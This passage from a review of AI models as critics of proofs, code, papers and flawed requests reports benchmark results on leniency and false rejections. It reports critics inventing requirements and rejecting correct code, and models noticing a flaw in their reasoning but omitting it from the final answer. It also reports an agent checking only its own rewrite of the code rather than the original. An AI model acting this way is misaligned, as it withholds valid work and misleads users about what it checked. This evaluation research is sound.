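Pandit and colleagues, most of them at Salesforce AI Research, built Hard2Verify in October 2025 to make that shortcut less useful. They collected 80 recent problems from ten competitions or problem lists, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. Most are open-ended and call for an argument such as a proof, so a critic can't just compare the final answer with a memorized one.

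GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, all with extended reasoning on. After filtering, 200 solutions remained, with a total of 1,860 steps. Fifty-two annotators worked on the grading, which took an average of 90 minutes per solution, plus 63 minutes for review. They marked a step correct only if it was both true and properly supported, and judged 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

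Pandit and colleagues tested 29 critics. Six are process reward models, and the rest are general models that the researchers prompted. In the step-level task, the critic labels every step as correct or incorrect. Here are the results for 14 of the prompted models:

| Critic | Wrong steps rejected (%) | Correct steps accepted (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.72 | 94.35 | 85.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.59 | 88.15 | 83.09 |
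| gpt-oss-120B | 61.67 | 94.54 | 74.64 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 57.31 | 93.06 | 70.93 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 47.69 | 97.41 | 64.03 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.77 | 95.65 | 61.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.72 | 97.50 | 60.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.56 | 92.96 | 53.51 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.79 | 94.17 | 52.91 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.03 | 91.94 | 51.77 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.56 | 88.33 | 47.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.26 | 96.76 | 26.36 |
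| GPT-4.1 | 14.10 | 98.24 | 24.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.13 | 98.43 | 18.37 |

Among the Qwen3 models, size no longer predicts rank. The models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters score 53.51, 52.91 and 51.77. These scores are effectively tied and are not good evidence of a decline, because a rejection rate near 37% on 780 wrong steps has a standard error of at least 1.7 percentage points. But if size were what mattered, a fourfold increase should have produced some visible gain.

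Qwen3-30B-A3B scores ten points higher than Qwen3-32B even though it uses only about three billion of its parameters per token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is built the same way and is nearly eight times larger, scores just two points higher than the 30B model.

Qwen3-8B has about twice the balanced F1 of Qwen2.5-72B, a model nine times its size. Part of this gap reflects leniency. On balanced accuracy, which lowers a lopsided critic's score less, Qwen3-8B leads by 9 points (65.3 to 56.0), compared with 27 on balanced F1. Leniency also explains why Qwen2.5-14B scores higher than Qwen2.5-72B on this benchmark but lower on ProcessBench.

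Acceptance rates vary little, ranging from 84% to 98% across all 23 prompted models, while the share of wrong steps rejected ranges from 10% to 79%. Weak critics fail on Hard2Verify because they mark nearly every step correct. Llama-3.1-8B did the opposite on ProcessBench, objecting to almost everything.

Pandit and colleagues examined ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, which accepts 97% of correct steps and rejects 37% of wrong ones. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. Seed-OSS accepted the step without mentioning that this doesn't follow. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out, and Seed-OSS accepted that too. To catch either mistake, a critic has to notice that something is missing from the argument, which redoing the arithmetic would not reveal.

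A critic can also detect that a solution is flawed but misidentify where the error is. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes this mistake from objecting to a step in a correct solution, and GPT-5 makes both. It finds fault with 93.7% of the flawed solutions when it labels every step, but identifies the first error in only 62.7% of them when asked for it directly. It also objects to 14% of the fully correct solutions, though this figure is rough because the published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions are fully correct.

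Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 differ in more than reasoning training, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. A cleaner test varies how long the same model reasons. GPT-5 and OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, have low, medium and high reasoning settings. Going from low to high raised the step-level score from 59.69 to 70.93 for gpt-oss-20B and from 61.46 to 74.64 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5's score rose by about 12% in relative terms.

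At the low reasoning setting, the larger open model scores less than two points above the smaller one, despite being six times its size. The smaller model at the high setting beats the larger one at the low setting by more than nine points. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick attempts by gpt-oss-20B barely improves its results. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is sequential work, so a critic gains more from spending longer on each step than from repeating a quick reading.

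Reasoning training evidently helps some models with critique much more than others. GLM-4.5-Air, which its developer presents as a reasoning model, scores only 29.40, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores ten points below the much smaller gpt-oss-20B.

### Grading full proofs in 2026

More recent work uses complete proofs instead of numbered steps. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compares two frontier models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with four smaller open models (gpt-oss at 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 at 35 and 122 billion). The models judged AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems from three data sets, all of which human experts had already graded. In the two data sets with marks out of seven, a proof counted as correct only if it had earned full marks.

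Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranges only from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where guessing would score 50%. Most of the gap again comes from leniency. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models also changed their verdict more often when given the same proof again.

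The prompt could matter more than the model. A strict prompt that required step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because the model began rejecting correct proofs.

Naik and colleagues then asked whether the smaller models were unable to find the errors or just weren't checking the proofs properly. They found that gpt-oss-120B sometimes repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and agreed with it, and sometimes filled a gap with its own argument and gave the proof credit for it. The researchers had a coding agent, Claude Code, search for prompts that would prevent these mistakes. One of the prompts it found tells the critic to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needs repairs.

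With 12 such prompts, gpt-oss-120B found 137 of 140 known errors at least once. This result overstates how well the model finds errors, because the agent had tuned the prompts on those same 140 proofs, GPT-5 Mini had supplied the descriptions of the errors, and some of the prompts also rejected more than a third of correct proofs.

In a more convincing follow-up, Naik and colleagues combined 12 calls to a model, using eight different prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. On ProofBench, a data set that the agent had not used for tuning, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, ahead of the frontier models. Repeating one prompt 12 times or merging all the prompts into one worked less well. So a smaller model can get close to frontier accuracy on olympiad proofs, but it needs 12 calls per proof. The frontier models were run without this method, and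 GPT-5.2 still missed about 5% of flawed proofs on the largest data set, compared with 14% for gpt-oss-120B with the combined prompts.

Harder proofs leave more room for improvement. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) includes a test called VerifierBench, in which critics judge model-written proofs in advanced mathematics. Its stricter score also checks whether a critic's reasons and its location of the error agree with those of human experts. These are the balanced F1 scores from July 2026:

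| Critic | Verdict only | Reasons and location also checked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5, high setting | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.4 | 55.2 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best critic on the stricter score, at 65.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the familiar leniency, accepting 94.0% of valid proofs but rejecting only 49.0% of invalid ones. GPT-5.5's verdicts were no better at the highest reasoning setting than at the next one down, so longer reasoning may have diminishing returns.

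Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, on Hard2Verify. They ran it eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps. The result isn't comparable with GPT-5's 78.72% from a single pass, because pooling the runs also adds false alarms.

The same procedure missed roughly 40% of the known errors in a set of 100 mathematics papers. GPT-5.5 was also tested on AI-written proofs of research problems, which mathematicians had refereed. It found 54% of the errors the referees had reported, and 76% of its objections matched one of those errors. When Barkallah and colleagues had the model rewrite each proof as short self-contained pieces and then check each piece separately, it found 66% of the errors with about the same precision. The set contained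 only 24 errors, so this is an improvement of about three errors.

Models can misjudge research-level proofs because they lack specialist knowledge. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a step-checking agent rejected three valid proofs in a set of 21 research-grade proofs. The paper attributes these errors to unfamiliarity with conventions that specialists leave unstated, rather than to faulty reasoning.

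Some of these tests no longer separate strong critics. The GSM8K part of ProcessBench has had little room for improvement since o1-mini scored 93.2 on it in 2024. ProcessBench as a whole is close to saturated for strong reasoning models, given that a 4-billion-parameter model now scores 80 and some of the labels are uncertain. Judging whole solutions on Hard2Verify is nearly as close to saturated, with GPT-5 scoring 89.5, but locating the first error is not. GPT-5 scored 75.7 on that task even when the researchers derived the location from its step labels, which worked better than asking for it directly. The tests on advanced and research-level proofs had the most room left in mid-2026, although labs have released stronger models since.

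### What size adds when training is held fixed

Among reasoning models that share a training recipe, extra parameters bring small gains. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters adds 4.1 points on ProcessBench for the Qwen models trained on R1's reasoning. Going from 20 to 120 billion adds 3.7 points on Hard2Verify for gpt-oss, and the three ordinary-sized Qwen3 models show no gain. Training a model to reason without changing its size adds 20 points or more on ProcessBench, and letting gpt-oss reason for longer adds 11 to 13 on Hard2Verify.

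Size matters more for models without reasoning training, but its benefits are less reliable. Much of the improvement on ProcessBench came from a better balance between accepting and rejecting solutions, and that balance did not hold on harder proofs. Qwen2.5-72B scored 9 points higher than Qwen2.5-14B on ProcessBench but 21 points lower on Hard2Verify.

We can learn little about the smallest reasoning models from these comparisons. The 8-billion model trained on R1's reasoning scored only 41.2 on ProcessBench, 32 points below the 14-billion one. The smaller model is a Llama and the larger is a Qwen, so the gap is weak evidence that reasoning training requires a certain model size. Qwen3-4B scored nearly twice as high as the Llama with half the parameters, so any minimum size for locating errors in competition mathematics is now below four billion parameters.

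## Finding errors in code, scientific papers and flawed questions

In mathematics, training a model to reason improved its critiques more than adding parameters did, and weak critics failed on hard proofs by accepting almost everything. Results from other fields mostly show the same pattern for size and reasoning, but in recent code review tests the weaker critics mostly reject too much correct code.

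### Early results on code

PaLM-2-L scored 54.14%, close to chance, on the code part of Google CriticBench, where it had to judge programs without running them. Luo and colleagues found this unsurprising, since even expert engineers often struggle to judge a program they can't run. They expected a code interpreter to help.

Their selection of problems also made the code items especially hard. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so they removed only the easy ones and kept those the generators usually failed. The gap between the two subjects therefore doesn't show that code is harder to critique.

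*CriticEval* tested the effect of execution directly, by including code tasks with and without the results of running the program. These are averages over all the models it evaluated:

| Answers being judged | Correlation with human ratings | Written feedback (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics worked in words | 22.56 | 3.55 |
| Mathematics solved by writing a program | 27.80 | 3.35 |
| Code, with execution results | 13.38 | 3.07 |
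| Code, without execution results | 10.37 | 2.77 |

Execution results helped critics only slightly. They rated mathematical solutions written as programs at least as reliably as solutions written in words, so reading code was not itself the obstacle.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-Judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compared critics ranging from models with about one billion parameters to GPT-4-turbo. The small models did poorly. GPT-4-turbo did best but still often misjudged whether a function was correct.

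### Reasoning models on competition programs

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 critics on a simpler task, picking the correct one of two answers. The 5,352 pairs of answers come from programming-contest problems and cover writing a program, repairing a faulty one, and predicting the right output for a test input. Models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the answers, and unit tests or known outputs determined which were correct. Each critic saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average of the two. Guessing scores 50%.

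| Critic | Reasoning model | Accuracy over the three tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | 79.93 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 76.40 |
| Claude Opus 4 | yes | 76.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 72.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 71.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's reasoning | yes | 67.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 65.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B trained on R1's reasoning | yes | 64.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 59.12 |
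| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | no | 57.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 54.80 |

The pattern resembles the one in mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained on R1's reasoning scores more than ten points higher than Qwen2.5-Coder, a model of the same size and generation specialized for programming. Qwen3-8B is a quarter of the size of Qwen2.5-Coder and scores eight points higher.

Increasing model size improves scores less. Qwen3 gains 5.6 points from 8 to 14 billion parameters and 1.2 points from 14 to 32 billion. Most of the first gain comes from the test-output task, where the 8-billion-parameter model scores 54.05 and the other two score about 67. When choosing between programs, the three models score 71.23, 72.40 and 74.89, from smallest to largest.

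That small benefit disappeared when Jiang and colleagues had critics rate each program separately from 1 to 5, which is closer to ordinary critique. Qwen3-8B gave the correct program the higher rating in 38.7% of pairs, Qwen3-14B in 45.5% and Qwen3-32B in 39.5%. In about half of the pairs, both programs got the same rating. A critic that is good at choosing between two programs may therefore be much worse at judging one program alone.

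### Few missed bugs, many false alarms

Two studies from November 2026 tested how well models judge whether a single piece of code is correct. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) uses Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of its 114 pairs contains a correct and a buggy version of a circuit module, written to the same specification. Most of the bugs are real mistakes by code-writing models, and engineers inserted the rest by hand. The critic sees one module at a time and can't simulate it.

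| Critic | Buggy modules accepted (%) | Correct modules rejected (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with thinking | 2.6 | 1.8 | 97.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9 | 5.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 13.2 | 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 11.4 | 93.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.8 | 14.9 | 91.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.6 | 15.8 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 28.9 | 83.8 |
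| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5 | 38.6 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6 | 53.5 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 58.8 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3 | 41.2 | 66.2 |

Eleven of the twelve critics miss almost no bugs and differ mainly in how much correct code they reject. This reverses the pattern on Hard2Verify. Mahmud read the false rejections and found critics misapplying Verilog's rules, inventing requirements that weren't in the specification, and objecting to legal features of newer versions of the language.

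Model size again explains little of the difference in performance. GPT-4.1 does no better than GPT-4.1 mini, and Claude Haiku 5.5 beats Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from a higher tier but an older generation.

The prompt accounts for part of the gap between models. By default, critics had to state their verdict before their reason. In 15 responses, a model contradicted its own verdict after working through the logic. When Mahmud asked for the reason first and told critics to trace the circuit's signals step by step, three models that normally give short answers improved by 11 to 16 points, with GPT-4.1 rising from 70% to 86%. Putting the reason first added about 8 points without the tracing instruction, but the instruction didn't help when the verdict still came first. Models that already reasoned at length changed little, so some of their advantage comes from reasoning before they answer.

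Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, tested six small current models from six developers on 1,036 short Python and Java programs. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. False rejections ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna. Many of the problems come from HumanEval, which Luo and colleagues also used, but the bugs here were planted, and the buggy programs were not chosen for passing most of the tests. Comparing these results with PaLM-2-L's near-chance score therefore overstates the progress since 2023.

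Some of the apparent false alarms were correct rejections of faulty programs. Farrag searched for inputs that would break the 424 supposedly correct programs and found defects in 79. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate fell from 10.6% to 3.7%. The corrected rate may be slightly too low, because the search concentrated on programs that a critic had rejected.

The faulty labels also make the study's best evidence on size harder to interpret. Farrag compared two of the small models with stronger models from the same developers, using a prompt that also asked for an explanation and a fix. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled correct, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4% and Qwen 3.8 Flash 18.4%. These rates may overstate the stronger models' advantage in accuracy, because 79 of the 424 programs were actually defective. Opus rejected only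 about 16 programs, so it must have accepted at least 63 of the defective ones, and some of Haiku's extra rejections may have been right. Accepting some of the defective programs is defensible, since at least 22 of them fail only at numeric limits, such as when an integer grows too large to store.

Running code has helped less than Luo and colleagues expected. When Farrag showed the six critics what each program returned on the examples in its specification, false rejections fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Farrag also let a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra run programs while reviewing HumanEval code. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. It used commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of them it ran only its own rewrite of the program, which can't show whether the original was faulty.

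### Patches written by coding agents

Real software changes are harder to judge than short functions, because the mistake is often something the programmer left out. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix reported problems in open-source Python projects. Of these, 101 failed hidden tests, 76 of them because of an omission.

In one case, the agent had to make Django, a web framework, reject any value other than true or false in a certain type of query. It added a check that the value was one of those two, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so 1 still got through. The patch looked finished, with a change in the right place and its own test.

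Guo and colleagues had six language models accept a patch, reject it or mark it as uncertain. The models with disclosed sizes had 8 to 235 billion parameters. Shown only the patch, Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine patches with omissions in a small development set, and GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects. Both almost never rejected a good patch. The researchers then added an organised but unchecked summary of the requirements, the changed code and the work that might be missing. With this summary, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the good patches. GPT-4.1 went from very lenient to very harsh because its input changed, so neither tendency is a fixed property of a model or of code as a subject.

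Guo and colleagues found no consistent relation between model size and quality. With the organised summary, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 caught 28% of defects, while Llama-3.1-8B caught 70%. The catch rate alone can't show that Llama is the better critic.

Five of the six critics got better at both catching defects and accepting good patches when they saw the results of the official tests, and GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120B then judged all 122 remaining patches correctly. But those tests had also determined the labels, so this measures whether a critic can use a decisive result it is given. When Guo and colleagues replaced the official tests with automatic checks that a real reviewer could run, their system caught 76% of defects but also rejected 66% of good patches.

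### Errors inserted into scientific papers

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) gave critics whole papers to check. They started with 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each listed a paper's main claims and then rewrote passages so that a claim no longer held. A fresh copy of the same model discarded errors that looked too easy, then searched the altered paper for errors. Xi and colleagues dropped every error it found. Only 32% of Gemini's errors and 5% of GPT-5's survived all the steps. The team then kept one error per paper from each model's set, which left 713 pairs of a paper and an error.

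The critic reads the altered paper as a PDF and returns up to ten short excerpts, with the most suspicious first. It succeeds if any of them matches a passage affected by the error.

| Critic | First excerpt (%) | Top three (%) | Top ten (%) | Median number of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 39.1 | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 35.2 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 23.4 | 4–5 |
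| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 21.5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 15.7 | 19.8 | 4 |

GPT-5 leads at every list length. It leads even on the errors it inserted itself, although the filter had removed the ones it found in the earlier search. But much of the spread in the top-ten column reflects how many guesses each model made. DeepSeek is far ahead of Grok 4 when ten guesses are allowed, level with it at three and behind it at one.

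These results don't show how size affects error-finding, because each family appears at only one size. The model's generation clearly mattered, though. Xi and colleagues first tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which often found no errors, and replaced it with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Using inserted errors let Xi and colleagues compare critics on thousands of answers without asking experts to read every paper. Annotators checked 59 errors inserted by Gemini and 59 by GPT-5, and judged 90% and 97% of them, respectively, to be genuine scientific errors.

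Planted bugs are much less informative about how many mistakes a critic would catch in practice. Mahmud tested this on 42 circuit designs that each had a real bug and a planted one, made by changing a single operator. The twelve critics missed the real bug in 28 of 504 judgments and the planted one in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that a changed operator stands out, while a model's own bug sits in code that was written to look right. Farrag's study also used planted bugs, so it may overstate how well critics find real ones.

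FLAWS, by contrast, probably understates how well models find errors, because its filter removed the errors that models find easily. GPT-5's score of 39.1% would have been higher with a milder filter, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 would miss 61% of the serious errors in ordinary papers.

The scoring also barely penalizes false alarms, since a mistaken excerpt only takes up a place in the critic's list. Some excerpts counted as mistaken may point to real errors that the conference's reviewers missed. A reviewer using these models would have to check up to ten passages per paper, with at best a 39% chance that at least one contains the inserted error.

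### False premises that nobody asks about

In all of these tests, the critic is told to look for errors. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests whether models notice a problem without that instruction. It contains 4,623 requests for recommendations of films, news stories, local businesses, sports products and books. Each request comes with data about the user and the available items, and each contains one flaw. For example, a user asks for a book with type larger than 12 points, but the data doesn't include type sizes. A good answer points out the missing information instead of recommending a book and inventing its type size.

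Three language models judged the responses. The location score below gives full credit for identifying the cause of the problem and half credit for a related but incomplete diagnosis. It covers only the flaws that the tested model noticed.

| Model | Flaws noticed (%) | Location score once noticed (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.8 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.6 | 0.92 |
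| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.3 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 59.1 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.0 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 56.5 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.8 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.7 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.1 | 0.55 |

The models detected 51.5% of the flaws on average, or 58% without the two old Llama models. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most, but the top seven models are within two points of each other. Qwen3.5-Plus narrowly leads on a combined score that also counts how well the model handles the problem.

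The average location score is 0.84, so Chen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is noticing the flaw. They are probably right, but the score somewhat overstates how well models locate flaws, because the flaws that a model notices are likely to be the more obvious ones.

Larger models do slightly better within each family. Llama gains 3.6 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4 gains 5.5 between its 284-billion and 1.6-trillion versions. Qwen3.5 gains 3.3 between 35 and 122 billion, but no more at 397 billion. The differences between families are much larger. Qwen3.5-35B finds more than twice as many flaws as Llama-3.1-70B, a model twice its size. The cause of that gap is unclear, because the Llamas are the only models in the test without reasoning training but are also about two years older than the rest.

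On 400 matched pairs of requests, the models objected to 49.45% of the flawed requests and only 0.55% of the sound ones. Detection depended far more on the type of flaw than on which of the newer models was used. On average, models noticed the flaw in 76.8% of requests that relied on unavailable information, but in only 10.0% of those that left out details needed to make a recommendation. Some of the misses in this second group are arguably not failures, since a person given a vague request for a recommendation might reasonably just suggest something.

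Models also sometimes mention a flaw in their reasoning but leave it out of the final answer. Chen and colleagues examined the written reasoning of seven models and sorted each model's responses by reasoning length. Detection peaked at moderate lengths, where the reasoning mentioned the flaw in 84% of cases and the final answer mentioned it in 63%. A test that doesn't ask the model to look for errors therefore measures how readily it contradicts the user as well as how well it finds the error.

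*MMPCBench*, which combines flawed questions with images, gave similar results. The 14 models tested noticed 33.2% of the flaws on average, and the reasoning models among them also often identified a problem in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. The ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL noticed the most flaws, 53% to 60%. GPT-5.1 on its high reasoning setting noticed only 31.7%, though it diagnosed those more precisely. On the composite score out of 100, models from the same family were within 10 points of each other, while models from different families could be more than 30 apart. Qwen3-VL's score rose from 38.7 at 8 billion parameters to 47.4 at 235 billion, but Google's Gemma 3 showed almost no improvement between 4 and 27 billion.

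## Whether critique skill follows problem-solving skill

Reasoning training improves critique more than extra parameters do, and it also makes models better at solving problems. Models may therefore become better critics only because they can work out more of the right answers themselves. If so, ordinary test scores would predict critique scores, and a model would be of little use for checking work it could not do itself.

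### Solving and critiquing in Tsinghua CriticBench

Lin and colleagues had 15 general models solve the questions in their benchmark as well as judge other models' answers to them. Here are the results for eight of the models, with the critique scores that they got when the prompt included worked examples:

| Model | Questions solved (%) | Critique (error-class F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 31.66 | 41.33 |
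| Vicuna-13B | 39.58 | 46.05 |
| Vicuna-33B | 42.27 | 51.83 |
| Phi-2 | 45.23 | 25.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.37 | 55.70 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 51.53 | 59.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.72 | 59.88 |
| GPT-4 | 74.33 | 86.04 |

Lin and colleagues describe the relation between critique and problem-solving skill as linear, with critique improving about as fast as solving. The published scores for all 15 models give a Pearson correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect straight line and 0 no linear relation. Without GPT-4, which is far ahead on both measures, the correlation falls to 0.67. Ten of the models were also tested with a prompt that had no worked examples and asked only for a verdict, which lowered their correlation from 0.79 to 0.61.

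Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, is the clearest exception. It solves more questions than Vicuna-33B but has half its critique score. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because of its training data, which consisted of high-quality web text and of textbooks and exercises written with help from GPT-3.5. Such material helps a model learn to produce good answers but contains few bad ones to criticise. Like Vicuna-13B, Phi-2 may also have had a low F1 because it flagged few answers. It scored 39.04 when asked only for a verdict, so its low critique score was partly due to the prompt.

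The relation also varies by subject. Models scored lower on critique than on solving in algorithmic tasks, but higher on critique in mathematics and code. The two scores are on different scales, so this doesn't show that mathematics is easier to check than to do. Flagging every answer as wrong gives an F1 of about 68, which is higher than the percentage of questions that any model except GPT-4 could solve.

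### Correct answers with wrong verdicts

Someone who can solve the razor problem should be able to see that 75 cents is wrong. Lin and colleagues checked whether models behave this way by comparing their results question by question. Every model was inconsistent. Sometimes a model solved a question, and could even correct the answer it was shown, but gave the wrong verdict on that answer. Models also often gave the right verdict on an answer when they could neither solve the question nor correct the answer. Larger models were more consistent, and they failed at all three tasks less often.

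Some of the correct verdicts must have been luck, because a critic that cannot solve a question still has an even chance of guessing whether an answer is right.

Larger models are more consistent partly because they succeed more often at both solving and critiquing, which raises consistency even if the two skills are unrelated. If the skills were unrelated and a model succeeded at each on half the questions, its two results would match (both successes or both failures) on 50% of the questions. If it succeeded at each on 90% of the questions, the results would match on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

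### How the relation changes with difficulty

Zhou and colleagues measured both skills much more finely. They took 4,444 problems from 12 public benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college subjects, and 901 multiple-choice problems on logical or scientific reasoning. GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters answered each problem 64 times. The study measures a model's solving skill by its pass rate, the share of its answers that are correct, and a problem's difficulty by the average pass rate of all 15 models on it.

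The same 15 models then acted as critics. From each model's 64 answers to a problem, the researchers drew eight, with four correct and four wrong where possible. Each critic judged the sampled answers from every model, including its own, and gave about 533,000 verdicts. Each critic's score is its balanced accuracy.

Over all problems together, better solvers are better critics, and the relation is close to a straight line in mathematics and on the college subjects. When Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty, they found three different patterns:

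- On hard problems, with average pass rates of 10% to 30%, solving skill makes little difference. In mathematics, balanced accuracy rises at first and then levels off at about 65%. In the other subjects it hardly rises at all.
- On medium problems, with pass rates of 40% to 50%, the relation is linear and the correlation is above 0.9.
- On easy problems, with pass rates of 80% to 90%, the relation is linear until a critic can solve about 90% of them. Beyond that point, tiny differences in solving skill go with large differences in critique.

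On medium problems, critique skill can correlate highly with solving skill even if it improves only slightly as solving skill rises. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 75% as a critic, while a critic that solved only about 50% of them scored about 70%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the plateau on hard problems to the fact that even their best critics could not solve them reliably. The labels may also contribute, because they depend only on the final answer. Many olympiad solutions with the right answer contain a faulty step, and a strong critic is marked wrong for pointing it out, which would flatten the line on the hardest problems.

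The simpler explanation for the pattern on easy problems is that almost every model can solve almost all of them, so pass rates bunch near 100% and no longer separate strong models from weaker ones. Critique scores still separate them. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had pass rates of nearly 100%, but their balanced accuracy differed by about ten points. Zhou and colleagues also found cases in which a critic could solve a problem but missed a subtle mistake in another model's solution.

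These patterns affect which critic is worth paying for. Zhou and colleagues also used critics as filters, discarding the answers a critic rejected and measuring the share of the rest that were correct. On the easiest and hardest mathematics problems, GPT-4o was little better as a filter than Qwen2.5-7B, and neither raised the share of correct answers by more than about ten percentage points.

### Solving the problem and comparing answers

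The acceptance rate for correct answers rose steadily as problems became easier, while the error detection rate showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues read the critiques and found that critics often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. A critic that makes a mistake in its own solution will then reject a correct answer because the two disagree.

To find out how common this was, they sampled 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty and had GPT-4.1 mini check whether GPT-4o's critiques included its own solution, and whether that solution contained a mistake. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. Most wrongful rejections therefore had some other cause, unless GPT-4.1 mini overlooked many mistakes. The figure also covers only rejections, and GPT-4o may have made similar mistakes in critiques that accepted the answer, so it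 is unclear how many of the rejections the mistakes caused.

Suppose a critic uses only this strategy, solving a problem correctly with probability s and accepting an answer only if it matches its own. It accepts correct answers at a rate of s. It rejects a wrong answer whenever it solves the problem correctly or makes a different mistake, so its error detection rate ranges from s, if its mistakes always match the generator's, to 100%, if they never do. Its balanced accuracy must therefore fall between s and (1 + s) / 2.

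Here is that range beside the approximate scores that Zhou and colleagues give for mathematics:

| Average pass rate of problems | Critic | Critic's pass rate (%) | Range from comparing answers (%) | Actual balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B | 40 | 40–70 | 70 |
| 20–30% | Qwen3-32B | 60 | 60–80 | 70 |
| 40–50% | a weaker solver | 50 | 50–75 | 70 |
| 40–50% | Qwen3-32B | 80 | 80–90 | 75 |

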